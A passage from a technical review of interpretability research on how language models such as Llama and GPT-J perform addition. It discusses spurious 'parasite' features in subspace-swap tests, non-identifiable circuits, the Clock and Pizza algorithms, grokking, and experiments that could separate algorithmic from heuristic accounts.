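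A swap that did nothing would still score about 25%, because of how the pairs were made. In half of them, the source is a random problem. Of all combinations of two ones digits, 45% produce a carry, so the base and a random source have the same carry about half the time, and then the right result is no change. In the other half, the source keeps the tens digits of the base but reverses the carry, as with 17 + 75 and 11 + 71, so the result should always change.

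With the second kind of pair, a swap that copied the source's finished answer would pass the test, though it would fail on most of the random pairs. For 17 + 75 = 92, the algorithm without its carry predicts 82, which is also the answer to the source problem, 11 + 71.

Mueller and colleagues describe the Gemma results as chance and the Llama results as only faint signs of success. They suggest that the models may not represent a carry, or may represent it in a way that a linear method can't isolate. DAS did succeed on multiple-choice questions, locating where Llama stores the position of the right option with 91% accuracy at the best layer.

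Researchers found no convincing carry in Llama, but they readily found the connections that matter for the same kind of problem. The benchmark also scores circuit-finding methods by how far their circuits' behaviour departs from the full model's, averaged over circuits of many sizes. On addition and subtraction in Llama, the best methods scored between 0.00 and 0.01, where 0 is perfect and random circuits score 0.75.

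More flexible methods have not settled the matter. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a follow-up competition in which one team added a nonlinear function to DAS. In Llama, this raised the best accuracy for a city's country from 64% to 79%, but the best accuracy for the carry stayed at 65%.

The low scores are weak evidence that Llama adds with circles. We would expect them if it did, but they could also be low because the carry is at another position or spread over several layers.

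### How two unrelated directions can imitate a carry

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found a map that passes the carry test in Llama 3.1 8B. They argue that it passes by exploiting a coincidence and that the model doesn't use the "carry" the map picks out.

Their map is slightly freer than a rotation. It rotates the whole state, then applies an invertible linear map to just two of the new coordinates, which can stretch and skew them. The experimenter swaps only the first of the two. For any invertible matrix, swapping one coordinate amounts to

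$$\hat{h} = h_{\text{base}} + \langle r,\ h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}}\rangle\, w$$

The angle brackets denote the dot product. The swap measures how far the source and the base differ along $r$, then moves the base by a proportional amount along $w$. If $W$ is a rotation, $r$ and $w$ are the same direction. Otherwise, the swap can measure a difference along one direction and change the base along another.

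This makes it possible to join two kinds of direction, which Sutter and colleagues define as follows:

- A *discriminative direction* separates the inputs. There is a threshold such that every state with the feature (here, ones digits that add up to more than 9) lies beyond it on one side of zero, and every state without the feature lies beyond it on the other.
- A *steering direction* controls the output. If a state lies far enough along it one way, the model behaves as if the feature were present, and if it lies far enough the other way, as if it were absent.

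A map has found a *parasite feature* if it uses a discriminative direction to push states along a steering direction, even though the two directions are causally independent in the model.

The example of 24 + 13 shows how this could happen. Suppose two coordinates of the state are relevant. The first is 1 when the ones digits add to more than 9 and -1 when they don't, but the model doesn't use it to add. The second is 0 for every sum, but the model adds ten to its answer if an experimenter pushes it above 2 and subtracts ten if they push it below -2. The base is at (-1, 0) and the source is at (1, 0).

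Let the swap read along (1, 0) and write along (1, 1.5). The source and the base differ by 2 in the first coordinate, so the base moves to

$$(-1,\ 0) + 2 \times (1,\ 1.5) = (1,\ 3)$$

The second coordinate is now above 2, and the model answers 47. When 28 + 17 is the base instead, the state moves to (-1, -3) and the model answers 35, again as column addition predicts. If both problems have a carry, or neither has, the difference is 0 and the answer stays the same. Every swap therefore gives the result expected from a model with a carry, even though this model doesn't have one.

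A rotation would fail here because it has to read and write along the same direction. It can therefore move the second coordinate by at most 1, which is half the distance between the two problems along the first coordinate. The freer map can multiply that movement by whatever factor is required.

Real states vary more than this, so Sutter and colleagues prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever the two directions are not parallel and

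$$\frac{m + t}{2d} < \frac{g}{s}$$

Here $t$ is the threshold of the steering direction, and $d$ is the threshold of the discriminative direction. Along the steering direction, $m$ is the largest value of any state, and $g$ is the smallest distance between a state and the threshold. Along the discriminative direction, $s$ is the largest difference between two states of the same kind.

Suppose the first coordinate has an absolute value between 0.9 and 1.1, taking both signs, and the second stays within 0.1 of zero. Then $m$ is 0.1, $t$ is 2, $d$ is 0.9, $g$ is 1.9 and $s$ is 0.2. The left side is about 1.17 and the right side is 9.5, so the condition holds easily. Any factor between these two values would work in place of 1.5. A smaller factor would be too weak to change the answer, and a larger one would change it even when the two problems had the same carry.

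They also prove a version for rotations, under stricter conditions. The two groups of inputs must be far enough apart for the swap to work without amplification. Parasites are therefore less likely in ordinary DAS but still possible.

### When are two directions independent?

The definition depends on the two directions being causally independent, a term Sutter and colleagues do not define formally. They offer two conditions that they think are generally sufficient, though not necessary. In the data, the directions should concern unrelated properties, such as the gender of a sentence's subject and whether its verb is plural. In the subspace, moving along the discriminative direction should not shift the point where the steering direction changes the output.

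They first built a task that clearly meets the condition on the data. They trained maps on Pythia-1B, a small open model, to make the gender of a singular subject control the number of the verb, so that "the man" takes "is" and "the woman" takes "are". There is no reason for a model trained on English to contain such a rule. Training the freer map nevertheless produced a coordinate that seemed to implement it, and the coordinate worked on new sentences.

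The same thing happened in Qwen2-1.5B. On a logarithmic scale of how far the swap shifted the odds, the freer map scored 2.83 at its best layer and a rotation scored 2.03. In GPT-2 medium, the rotation did just as well (2.53 against 2.46). That may mean ordinary DAS found a parasite there, but the question remains open.

The carry is a harder case because it doesn't clearly meet the condition on the data. In any column method, whether the ones digits sum to more than 9 is closely related to whether to add ten to the answer. So the claim that this feature is a parasite has to be based on measurements inside the model.

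### The case against the carry in Llama

Sutter and colleagues trained their maps on 34,400 pairs of problems and tested them on 1,000 others. The freer map worked best at layer 20 and far outperformed a rotation that, like the map, swapped a single coordinate. They then ran three checks on that layer.

In the first, they moved randomly chosen problems to points all over the plane formed by the two skewed coordinates and recorded how the answers changed. Problems with and without a carry formed two separate groups along one diagonal, while the regions where the model added or subtracted ten lay along the other diagonal. Both groups were in a region where the answer didn't change.

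This is the strongest evidence of the three. Moving problems such as 24 + 13 to the place where problems with a carry lie did not change their answers, although a working carry in the plane should have turned 37 into 47. The answer rose by ten only when a state was pushed beyond both groups. In a control task where the subject's number does determine the verb's, the inputs lay inside the matching output regions, as expected.

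In the second check, an ablation, they deleted the plane from the state, and accuracy on two-digit sums fell from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting random planes left it at 99.12% on average (± 0.13). They take this as strong evidence that the model doesn't need the plane to add, but note that self-repair could have hidden some of the loss. Passive redundancy could have hidden some too, because they measured accuracy rather than logits. The drop is tiny but slightly larger than the random deletions would suggest, and it would be useful to know whether the new errors were off by exactly ten.

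For the third check, they trained the map to add other amounts. If the source has a carry and the base doesn't, the answer should rise by $n$, and in the reverse case it should fall by $n$. With $n = 7$, swapping in a carry should change the answer to 24 + 13 from 37 to 44. No method of addition has a step that adds seven when the ones digits sum to more than 9. Yet the map was at least 96.6% accurate for every choice of $n$.

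Finding a coordinate that adds ten is hardly evidence of a carry, because the search would have found a coordinate for any amount. It isn't evidence against a carry either, because a model that used column addition could still have directions that add seven, and the search would find those as well. Sutter and colleagues similarly concede that a real carry could exist in a nonlinear form.

The layer matters too. Feucht and colleagues found that the same model combines its inputs in the MLP of layer 18. If that is right, most of the addition is over by layer 20, and a carry the model used earlier might no longer affect the answer. The three checks discredit one coordinate, but they don't rule out a carry in layers 15 to 18.

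### How common parasites may be

Sutter and colleagues expect parasite features to be pervasive, because the conditions in their proof are easy to meet. States tend to group by features of the input, and steering directions seem to be plentiful. They found another parasite in Llama by making the topic of a short review control the sentiment the model predicted. The swap depended on whether the review was about food or entertainment, and it made the intended word, "positive" or "negative", 37 times more probable relative to the other, although the adjectives hadn't changed.

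They consider most parasites harmless, since no researcher would propose that gender controls plural verbs. A parasite is dangerous when it matches a plausible hypothesis. Their evidence for how common this is comes from four kinds of task they chose themselves, only one of which was based on a published hypothesis. This shows that parasites are easy to find when you look for them, but not what share of published DAS results they account for.

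### Earlier warnings about subspace swaps

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange, Geiger and Nanda, 2024) describes a related illusion that also combines two directions. The first separates the inputs but lies in the null space of the later layers, so changes along it don't affect them. The second is dormant, meaning that it has the same value on all ordinary inputs but would affect the output if changed. Swapping activations along a direction halfway between the two uses the inputs' difference along the first to change the value along the second. Makelov and colleagues considered such a result unfaithful because it relies on the first direction, which has no effect on the later layers.

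The worked example above is almost of this kind, since its second coordinate is 0 for every sum. A parasite has to meet fewer conditions. Its discriminative direction may hold information that the model uses for something else, its steering direction may be active on ordinary inputs, and the two directions needn't be at right angles. Sutter and colleagues therefore regard the earlier illusion as a special case of theirs.

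Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that using the null space need not be a fault. (Atticus Geiger, who helped develop DAS, is an author of both papers.) Suppose a model represents the carry as (1, 1) when there is one and (0, 0) when there isn't, and the next layer reads only the second coordinate. The natural direction for the carry is the diagonal between the two coordinate axes. A swap along the diagonal changes the first coordinate, which the next layer ignores, but it still changes the carry in the way the model does.

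The reply shows that involvement of the null space can't serve as the test of an illusion, but it doesn't make a successful swap through a parasite evidence that the model uses a carry. On ordinary inputs, both coordinates in the reply's example change together whenever the carry changes, whereas in a parasite only the discriminative coordinate changes, and the swap creates the connection to the other.

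A different problem arises when researchers place no limits on the map. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proved that, under some further assumptions, arbitrary nonlinear maps can align any algorithm with any network. For example, the state at the end of "24 + 13 =" contains enough information to work out the ones digits, so a powerful enough map could compute the carry itself and then find a state that makes the model answer 47. Arad and colleagues give the same warning about nonlinear versions of DAS and call for controls to check that the map hasn't learned the quantity on its own.

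Using only simple maps doesn't avoid this problem, as the parasites show. A skewed plane can't compute a carry, but it can connect one that is already readable to something that changes the answer. The network itself supplies both the readable carry and the component that changes the answer, whereas the trouble in the earlier proof came from the expressive power of the map.

Checking whether the altered state is unnatural won't reliably reveal a hidden pathway. Sutter and colleagues point out that the altered state may be one the model reaches on other inputs. In the experiments with planted hidden pathways, distance from natural states was also a poor way to detect them.

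### What a successful swap supports

Suppose a swap changes the model's answer from 37 to 47 and works on nearly all new pairs. This supports the claims that the state at that layer contains information about whether the ones digits sum to more than 9, in a form the map can extract, and that some change to the state makes the model add ten. The claim that this information leads the model to add ten in ordinary use needs other evidence.

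Testing on held-out operands is worthwhile because it shows that the map hasn't memorised its training pairs. A stricter version would train the map on sums with operands below 50 and test it on larger ones, which would show whether one direction serves the whole range. But neither test rules out a parasite, which can generalise as well as a real feature because its discriminative direction does. The carry map passed on 1,000 new problems, and the map for reviews passed on nouns and adjectives that weren't in its training data.

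Fixing the directions in advance is a better safeguard, because the optimiser can't then search for one that steers the answer. The experimenter could average the states for problems with a carry, subtract the average for problems without one, and move a state along the difference. In the worked example, this would move 24 + 13 from (-1, 0) to (1, 0) and leave the answer at 37. But the answers in the two sets of problems must have the same last digits. Over all combinations of ones digits, the answer's last digit averages 6 without a carry and about 2.7 with one, so comparing unmatched sets would find a direction for the last digit. Directions learned on another task are even more convincing, as when Feucht and colleagues used probes trained on sums to steer answers about months.

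It also helps to test the input and the output sides separately. On the input side, the experimenter changes only the discriminative coordinate, to a value that it takes on ordinary problems with a carry, and checks whether the answer rises by ten. On the output side, the question is whether the steering coordinate differs between ordinary problems with and without a carry. The results should be:

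| Test | A carry that the model uses | The parasite in the worked example |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the learned coordinate from 28 + 17 into 24 + 13 | 47 | 47 |
| Move 24 + 13 to where problems with a carry lie, in both coordinates | 47 | 37 |
| Compare the steering coordinate on ordinary problems | Differs with the carry | The same for all |
| Set both coordinates to their averages in 28 + 17 | Risk of an error of ten | 45 |

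The test in the second row swaps the whole plane, so the base takes on the source's actual values. A genuine carry passes this test, but the parasite fails because it depends on a push that no source contains. The test in the last row can mislead if other parts of the model also hold the information, so it is best to measure the logit of 35 as well as the answer.

These checks are easiest to apply to a quantity with two values, and the proofs about parasites cover only such quantities. A sum can take nearly 200 values, so swaps that produce the right answer each time are less likely to be a coincidence. How easily a parasite could produce the same result is an open question that directly affects how to interpret the DAS results for the sum at layer 18.

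## Which results would decide between an algorithm and heuristics

The discredited carry in Llama passed its swap test because the search was free to link two unrelated directions. A test can also accept too many explanations when the search lacks that freedom. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) showed this in networks small enough to list and test every possible circuit.

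One of these networks had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network can build XOR from simpler steps in several ways. For instance, it could check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or it could look for either "the first without the second" or "the second without the first". Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own, and each circuit's neurons fitted an average of 536 different sets of logical steps. They also used swaps to search the network for two candidate algorithms. Both passed the swap test perfectly, in 159 placements altogether.

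This problem is called *non-identifiability* because the criteria don't identify a single explanation. It was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons each, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms.

Arithmetic should be less ambiguous than XOR, which has only four inputs, whereas an explanation of subtraction up to 300 has to fit 45,451 problems. Networks that Méloux and colleagues trained on several logical functions at once did have fewer valid explanations, although the number showed no clear further drop after four functions. But as they point out, anyone who expects the problem to disappear in language models still has to show that it does. Until then, a good score on a knockout, keep-only or swap test isn't enough to choose between two accounts,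 and researchers need a measurement on which the accounts disagree.

### The Clock and the Pizza

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports such measurements for two small networks that added modulo 59, where the count returns to 0 after 58. One had ordinary attention and learned the Clock, which multiplies sines and cosines to add two angles. The other had all its attention weights fixed at the same value and learned a different procedure, the Pizza. Both networks represented numbers as points on circles and got every problem right, so their accuracy and input representations did not distinguish them.

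The Pizza averages the positions of the two operands. On a 12-hour dial, 3 and 5, 2 and 6, and 1 and 7 all add up to 8, and the midpoints of all three pairs lie on one line through the centre. The network only has to work out which line it is on, and for that it needs absolute values, which are easier for an MLP than multiplication. If $w$ is the angle of one step, the two procedures give a candidate answer $c$ these logits:

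$$Q_{\text{Clock}} = \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$
$$Q_{\text{Pizza}} = \left|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

The Clock's logit for the right answer is always 1. The Pizza's is 0.87 for 3 and 5, 0.5 for 2 and 6, and 0 for 1 and 7, because the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the dial. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is also the centre, so a single Pizza can't distinguish 1 + 7 from 2 + 8, although the sums are 8 and 10.

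The formulas therefore disagree about whether the difference between the operands matters, and Zhong and colleagues measured this in three ways:

| Measurement | Clock network | Pizza network |
|---|---|---|
| *Distance irrelevance* of the right answer's logit (0 if it depends only on the difference, near 1 if the difference hardly matters) | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| Similarity between the effects of nudging the first and the second operand | 33% | 99% |
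| Accuracy with only the three main circles left in the embeddings | 100% | 91.4% |

The second measurement works because the Pizza's output depends only on the average, so a small change to either operand has the same effect. The third is a keep-only test, and it was more informative than such tests usually are because the formulas predict which problems should fail. When only one circle was kept, the Pizza network's accuracy fell to zero at particular differences between the operands, while the Clock network's accuracy didn't depend on the difference.

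Many networks didn't fit either description. Only 34% of the one-layer networks and 6% to 12% of the deeper ones had circular representations. Zhong and colleagues suggest that some networks use one procedure on some circles and the other on the rest.

Even in cases that had seemed clear, it turned out to be harder to tell which algorithm a network uses. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, trained networks of the Pizza type and found that the Clock formula fitted their logits better than the Pizza formula did ($R^2$ of 0.98 against 0.86). When they looked only at the part of the MLP's output that comes from taking absolute values, the Pizza formula fitted better (0.99 against 0.85). The neurons also carry a weaker wave of twice the main frequency, which helps with the pairs that the Pizza handles badly. The networks therefore rely mainly on the Pizza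 mechanism, even though their output looks like the Clock's.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both procedures are versions of one algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. Each group of neurons supports a set of roughly evenly spaced answers, such as every fourth number, and sets with different spacings have only one answer in common, much as a range rule and a last-digit rule together leave only 158. Researchers who agree on every measurement could still disagree about whether to call the result one algorithm, two algorithms or a set of rules, unless they first agree on how detailed the description should be.

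### A mechanism read from the weights

The most complete explanation of how any trained network adds is still in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, by Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023). They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113 on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon memorised those pairs but failed on the others until about 10,000 passes through the data, when it began to get nearly all of them right. This delayed success is called *grokking*.

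Nanda and colleagues started with the weights. The matrix that turns MLP neurons into logits consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of five frequencies. They then projected the neurons' activations onto these directions. For the cosine of frequency 14, the two largest terms were 44.6 times the product of the operands' cosines and -43.6 times the product of their sines. Together these make roughly 44 times the cosine of the sum's angle, by the identity that the Clock relies on. Researchers couldn't isolate this step in GPT-J.

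Ablation results were consistent with the evidence from the weights. Removing any of the five frequencies from the logits made the predictions clearly worse, while removing everything else cut the loss (a measure of error) by 70%. This is hard to reconcile with the model using a large collection of other useful rules, because removing those should have increased the loss. In the closest result from a language model, Feucht and colleagues found that 28 neurons did slightly better on long month offsets without the rest of their MLP.

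Tests during training showed how the network's method changed, which no test of the finished network could show. At each stage, Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies and measured the network's performance on its training problems. For the first 1,400 passes, removing them did no harm, so the network must have been relying on memorised answers. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, removing them did more and more harm, although performance on new problems hadn't changed. The network then lost its memorised answers, and its accuracy on new problems jumped.

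*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, says researchers have demonstrated this kind of measure most completely in the controlled setting of grokking. It adds that they usually analyse the finished mechanism first and then look for it in earlier checkpoints. For a language model, they would need to know both the mechanism and which sums were in the training data.

### How much checking an explanation saves

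Yip and colleagues object that Nanda and colleagues described what goes into the MLP and what comes out, but not how the neurons turn one into the other. If the only way to check a description is to run the MLP on every input, the description doesn't explain the MLP.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, turned this idea into a measurement. They trained 151 small networks to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. (The task involves no addition.) They then used what they knew about the mechanism to prove, from the weights, that a network's accuracy is at least some figure:

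| What the proof uses | Operations, roughly | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so it runs all 16.8 million inputs | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% |
| The network's division into three paths | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| More of the mechanism within the paths | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |

A proof of this kind assumes that whatever the explanation leaves out does as much harm as possible, like an ablation with the worst possible replacement values. This removes the choice between zero, mean and resample ablation, and it prevents an average from hiding a group of failures. According to *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), the method evaluates an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together. But because the proof assumes the worst about each unexplained error, small errors add up quickly, and the guarantee can become worthless even though the real errors are tiny.

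Yip and colleagues applied the same standard to the Pizza's MLP. They found that its neurons approximate the integral

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\big[\cos(s+\phi)\big]\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big)$$

where $s = k(a+b)/2$, $k$ is the angle of one step, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each neuron contributes the area of one thin rectangle under the curve, as in a school exercise on estimating areas. The formula let them limit the error for all inputs without running any of them. The guarantee was that the error is at most 48% to 70% of the integral's typical size, depending on the frequency. The real error was 3% to 5%. They had explained enough to prove something, but the gap shows how much they still didn't understand about a single layer of 512 neurons. Llama 3 8B has more than 400,000 MLP neurons.

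### Where the two accounts disagree

A full proof for Llama is therefore out of reach for now, but researchers can still choose tests for which the accounts predict different results:

| Test | One rule for all operands predicts | Many narrow rules predict | What would leave it open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift one operand's representation before the sum forms, on pairs not used to fit the shift | The answer shifts correctly across the whole range | Success in some regions and failure in neighbouring ones | Success everywhere, because a complete set of rules would also use the shifted operand |
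| Write down the expected wrong answer before an intervention | One formula forecasts the errors for all pairs | Each group of problems needs its own forecast | Both accounts forecast the same error |
| Extend the operand range and measure the size of the explanation | Little growth | Steady growth as new ranges need new rules | Estimates too loose to show a trend |
| Map errors and logit margins over all problems | Column addition does worse with carries, and rotation does not | Weak spots at the edges of the neurons' ranges | Errors that depend only on the size of the numbers |
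| Follow which digits the model learns first | The same step begins to work for many problems together | Patterns that need few digits come first | The easy digits are also easy for the algorithm |
| Knock out parts jointly, and conditionally on earlier knockouts, measuring logits | Earlier and later steps depend on each other | Losses mostly add up | Backups, which fit either account |
| Run the same method on an untrained network, a false algorithm and a known mechanism | Only the true algorithm passes | Rules appear only where there are rules | The method passes a control that it should fail |

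### Shifted operands and forecast errors

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark came close to the first test when they patched fitted helices into GPT-J in place of an operand. Deleting the helix from the operand's state also did about as much damage as deleting the entire state. But they measured the rise in the right answer's logit, which doesn't show how often the model gave that answer, and they only tested operands up to 99.

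Feucht and colleagues' operand swaps in Llama often failed in plain addition. The pattern of those failures would be more useful than their number. If the failures are random, the swap may be imprecise. If the swap nearly always works for some operands and nearly always fails for others, Llama probably doesn't use one rule for all of them.

Feucht and colleagues have the best result on the second test, because they predicted that a patch from "6+8=" would make the model answer "February". The answers that were 100 too high are weaker evidence, because the researchers called them surprising and explained them afterwards. They say the model doesn't need the hundreds place for months, where sums are always small. If so, a patch from one plain sum into another shouldn't produce the error. The high success rate of the output swaps in plain addition fits that prediction.

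The Pizza algorithm can be tested without intervening on the model. If Llama used it on the circle of period 10, the right answer should get less support when the operands' last digits differ by 5. That circle would contribute nothing for 32 + 47, but 95% of its maximum for 34 + 45, which has the same sum. There would be no such dip under the Clock algorithm or under rules that depend only on the result. Other circles could compensate for the dip, as the doubled frequency does in the small networks, so it would be best to repeat the measurement with the other circles ablated.

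### Larger numbers, carries and the order of learning

The explanations differ in how much they grow when the operands go from below 100 to below 200. A table of answers grows from 10,000 entries to 40,000. If each range rule covers 30 results, like the rule for 150 to 180, covering every sum takes 14 rules instead of 7. Rotation needs at most one more circle, and column addition needs one more column, which uses the same digit sums.

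A count of the rules has to include how each neuron gets its information. "The result is between 150 and 180" is a short rule only if the result is already available. Otherwise, for 226 − 68, the explanation must also describe how the neuron determines from the two numbers that the result is in that interval, and this description could be as long as an algorithm for subtraction. Rules for the last digit of the result have the same problem, although their number doesn't grow with the range of numbers covered.

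An experimenter could run a rough version of this test now by repeating the keep-only search in Llama 3 8B with operands up to 50, 100, 200 and 400, and recording the size of the smallest set of neurons that preserves 95% of the right answers for each range. If the size stayed the same as the range grew, that would count against the heuristic account. An increase would be harder to interpret, since larger numbers may also require more precision from a general procedure. Comparing the sets of neurons that Nikankin and colleagues and Feucht and colleagues found can't replace this experiment, because the two studies differ in method and in the number of layers as well as in operand range.

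The error test is also easy to run. Nikankin and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B got 3% of additions wrong. At that rate, the 90,601 pairs of operands from 0 to 300 would give about 2,700 errors to sort. The test should compare problems that need a carry with problems that have the same answer but no carry, such as 36 + 29 with 34 + 31, because otherwise the size of the answer could explain the difference. Where errors are too rare, the test can instead use the margin between the correct answer's logit and the next highest.

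The evidence on carries is mixed. GPT-J's errors gave no clear sign of missed carries, but *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) found that carries delayed another model as it counted upwards within its prompt. The model settled on the right next number one digit later when the step involved a carry, and two digits later when the carry ran through several nines. However, counting up by one differs from adding two operands, and a model that had learned number patterns from text could show the same delay.

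To test whether a range has sharp edges, an experimenter could zero the neurons labelled "result between 150 and 180" and plot the damage for every result from 100 to 230. Damage that starts and stops sharply near 150 and 180 would suggest that the neurons follow a rule. If the damage rises and falls gradually, their activity probably follows a wave, and the label describes only the wave's peak.

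Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Models Are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* that language models learning multiplication mastered the first and last digits of the product early and struggled with the middle ones. This pattern matched how well the simplest "subgroups", mappings from a few input digits to one output digit, could predict each digit. The researchers conclude that models learn a series of shortcuts, starting with those that need the fewest digits, rather than the algorithm of multiplication.

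The order in which a model learns the digits of a product is evidence about which digits are easy for it, but it only weakly supports the conclusion that the model uses heuristics. A model gradually learning long multiplication would also get the first and last digits right before the middle ones. In 47 × 36 = 1,692, the last digit depends only on 7 × 6, and the first digit is 1 for every product of a number in the forties and a number in the thirties, since these run from 1,200 to 1,911. The 9 in the tens place depends on all four input digits and a carry. To separate the two accounts, one could compare accuracy on the middle digits alone across problems that need the same steps but different digit combinations. If the model is learning an algorithm, accuracy on these problems should improve together.

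### Testing the methods themselves

Joint and conditional knockouts would show whether the parts of an arithmetic circuit depend on one another, but their results are only as reliable as the method used to choose the parts. Researchers can use controls to detect a bad method before applying it to an open question.

Some published controls have worked, including the helix fitted to shuffled numbers and the false "carry" that adds seven. Liu and Chen planted the hidden pathways themselves, so theirs is the best control with a known mechanism in language models, but their tasks involved grammar and pronouns rather than arithmetic.

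The two main methods for studying arithmetic need to be tested on each other's best case. The network of Nanda and colleagues uses a known algorithm. At frequency 14, its neurons' activations repeat about every eight numbers (113/14 is 8.07), so the labelling method of Nikankin and colleagues might well label some of them "the result leaves a certain remainder when divided by 8". If it labelled most of the network's neurons this way, a high share of labelled neurons in Llama would not be evidence against an algorithm.

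Conversely, a probe can find a circle in a network that uses only narrow rules. Ten neurons could each detect a different last digit, with activation 1 for numbers ending in that digit and 0 for all others. If a probe multiplies the activation of the neuron for digit $d$ by $\cos(36° \times d)$ and adds up the results, it gets exactly $\cos(36° \times n)$ for every number $n$. Using sines instead gives the other coordinate. Together they form a perfect circle of period 10, although the network doesn't rotate anything. Other weights would give circles of period 5 and 2.

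Testing for circles of periods 3⅓ and 2½ would tell the two apart. The ten neurons contain these circles just as strongly as circles of periods 10, 5 and 2, while a model that stored only smooth circles of those last three periods would not contain them. Feucht and colleagues seem to have trained their probes only for whole-number periods. Kantamneni and Tegmark did cover fractional periods in their analysis of GPT-J and named peaks only at 2, 5 and 10, which suggests smooth circles. But they analyzed single numbers, and the question is about the sum.

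The same example may partly explain why steering Llama took so much force. If the model answers with the digit whose neuron is most active, turning the circles of periods 10, 5 and 2 at their normal size isn't enough to raise the last digit by one, because the other two circles still represent the old digit. The three circles would have to be about 1.7 times their normal size. This can't fully explain why Feucht and colleagues used a factor of 10, but digit rules would make normal-strength steering unreliable.

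A stronger control would use compiled transformers, networks whose weights a researcher derives from a written program. One could carry out column addition, another could rotate numbers on circles, and a third could apply range and digit rules. If a method correctly classified all three in a blind test, its results on Llama would deserve more trust.

For several of these tests on a language model's arithmetic, no published result has come to light, although the literature is large and some may exist:

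- the growth of the explanation with the operand range
- the dip in logits that the Pizza predicts for particular pairs of last digits
- the damage at the edges of the neurons' ranges
- the interactions between heuristics, measured in logits
- the labelling and Fourier methods applied to networks with known arithmetic

### When the model does both

The tests may well favour an algorithm for some problems and heuristics for others. In GPT-J, the helix raised the right answer's logit by 7.05 when the task was to subtract 23, while a polynomial with no circles raised it by 2.93. When the task was to divide by 5 and drop the remainder, both raised it by 4.55. Circles therefore seem to matter a great deal for the subtraction task and to add little for the division task. Division is also the only operator for which Nikankin and colleagues found neurons that promote a few unrelated answers, which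 look more like memorised exceptions than steps of a procedure.

The size of the operands could make a similar difference. Suppose a swap gives the predicted answer for 95% of pairs below 50 and for 20% of larger pairs. This would be strong support for an algorithm below 50 and almost none above. If 70% of the test pairs are small, the overall score is 72.5%, which could easily be misread as moderate support for an algorithm everywhere. Researchers would see the difference if they reported each test as a grid, with the size of each operand along the sides and a separate grid for each operator.

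Before they see the results, researchers should define which inputs each algorithm is supposed to cover. For example, they could specify sums below 100, sums with a carry, or sums of three-digit numbers. If they draw the boundaries around whichever inputs happened to succeed, they can count any patchy result as a success for several algorithms, each covering its own region. As the regions get smaller, "a different algorithm for each region" becomes the same claim as "many narrow rules".
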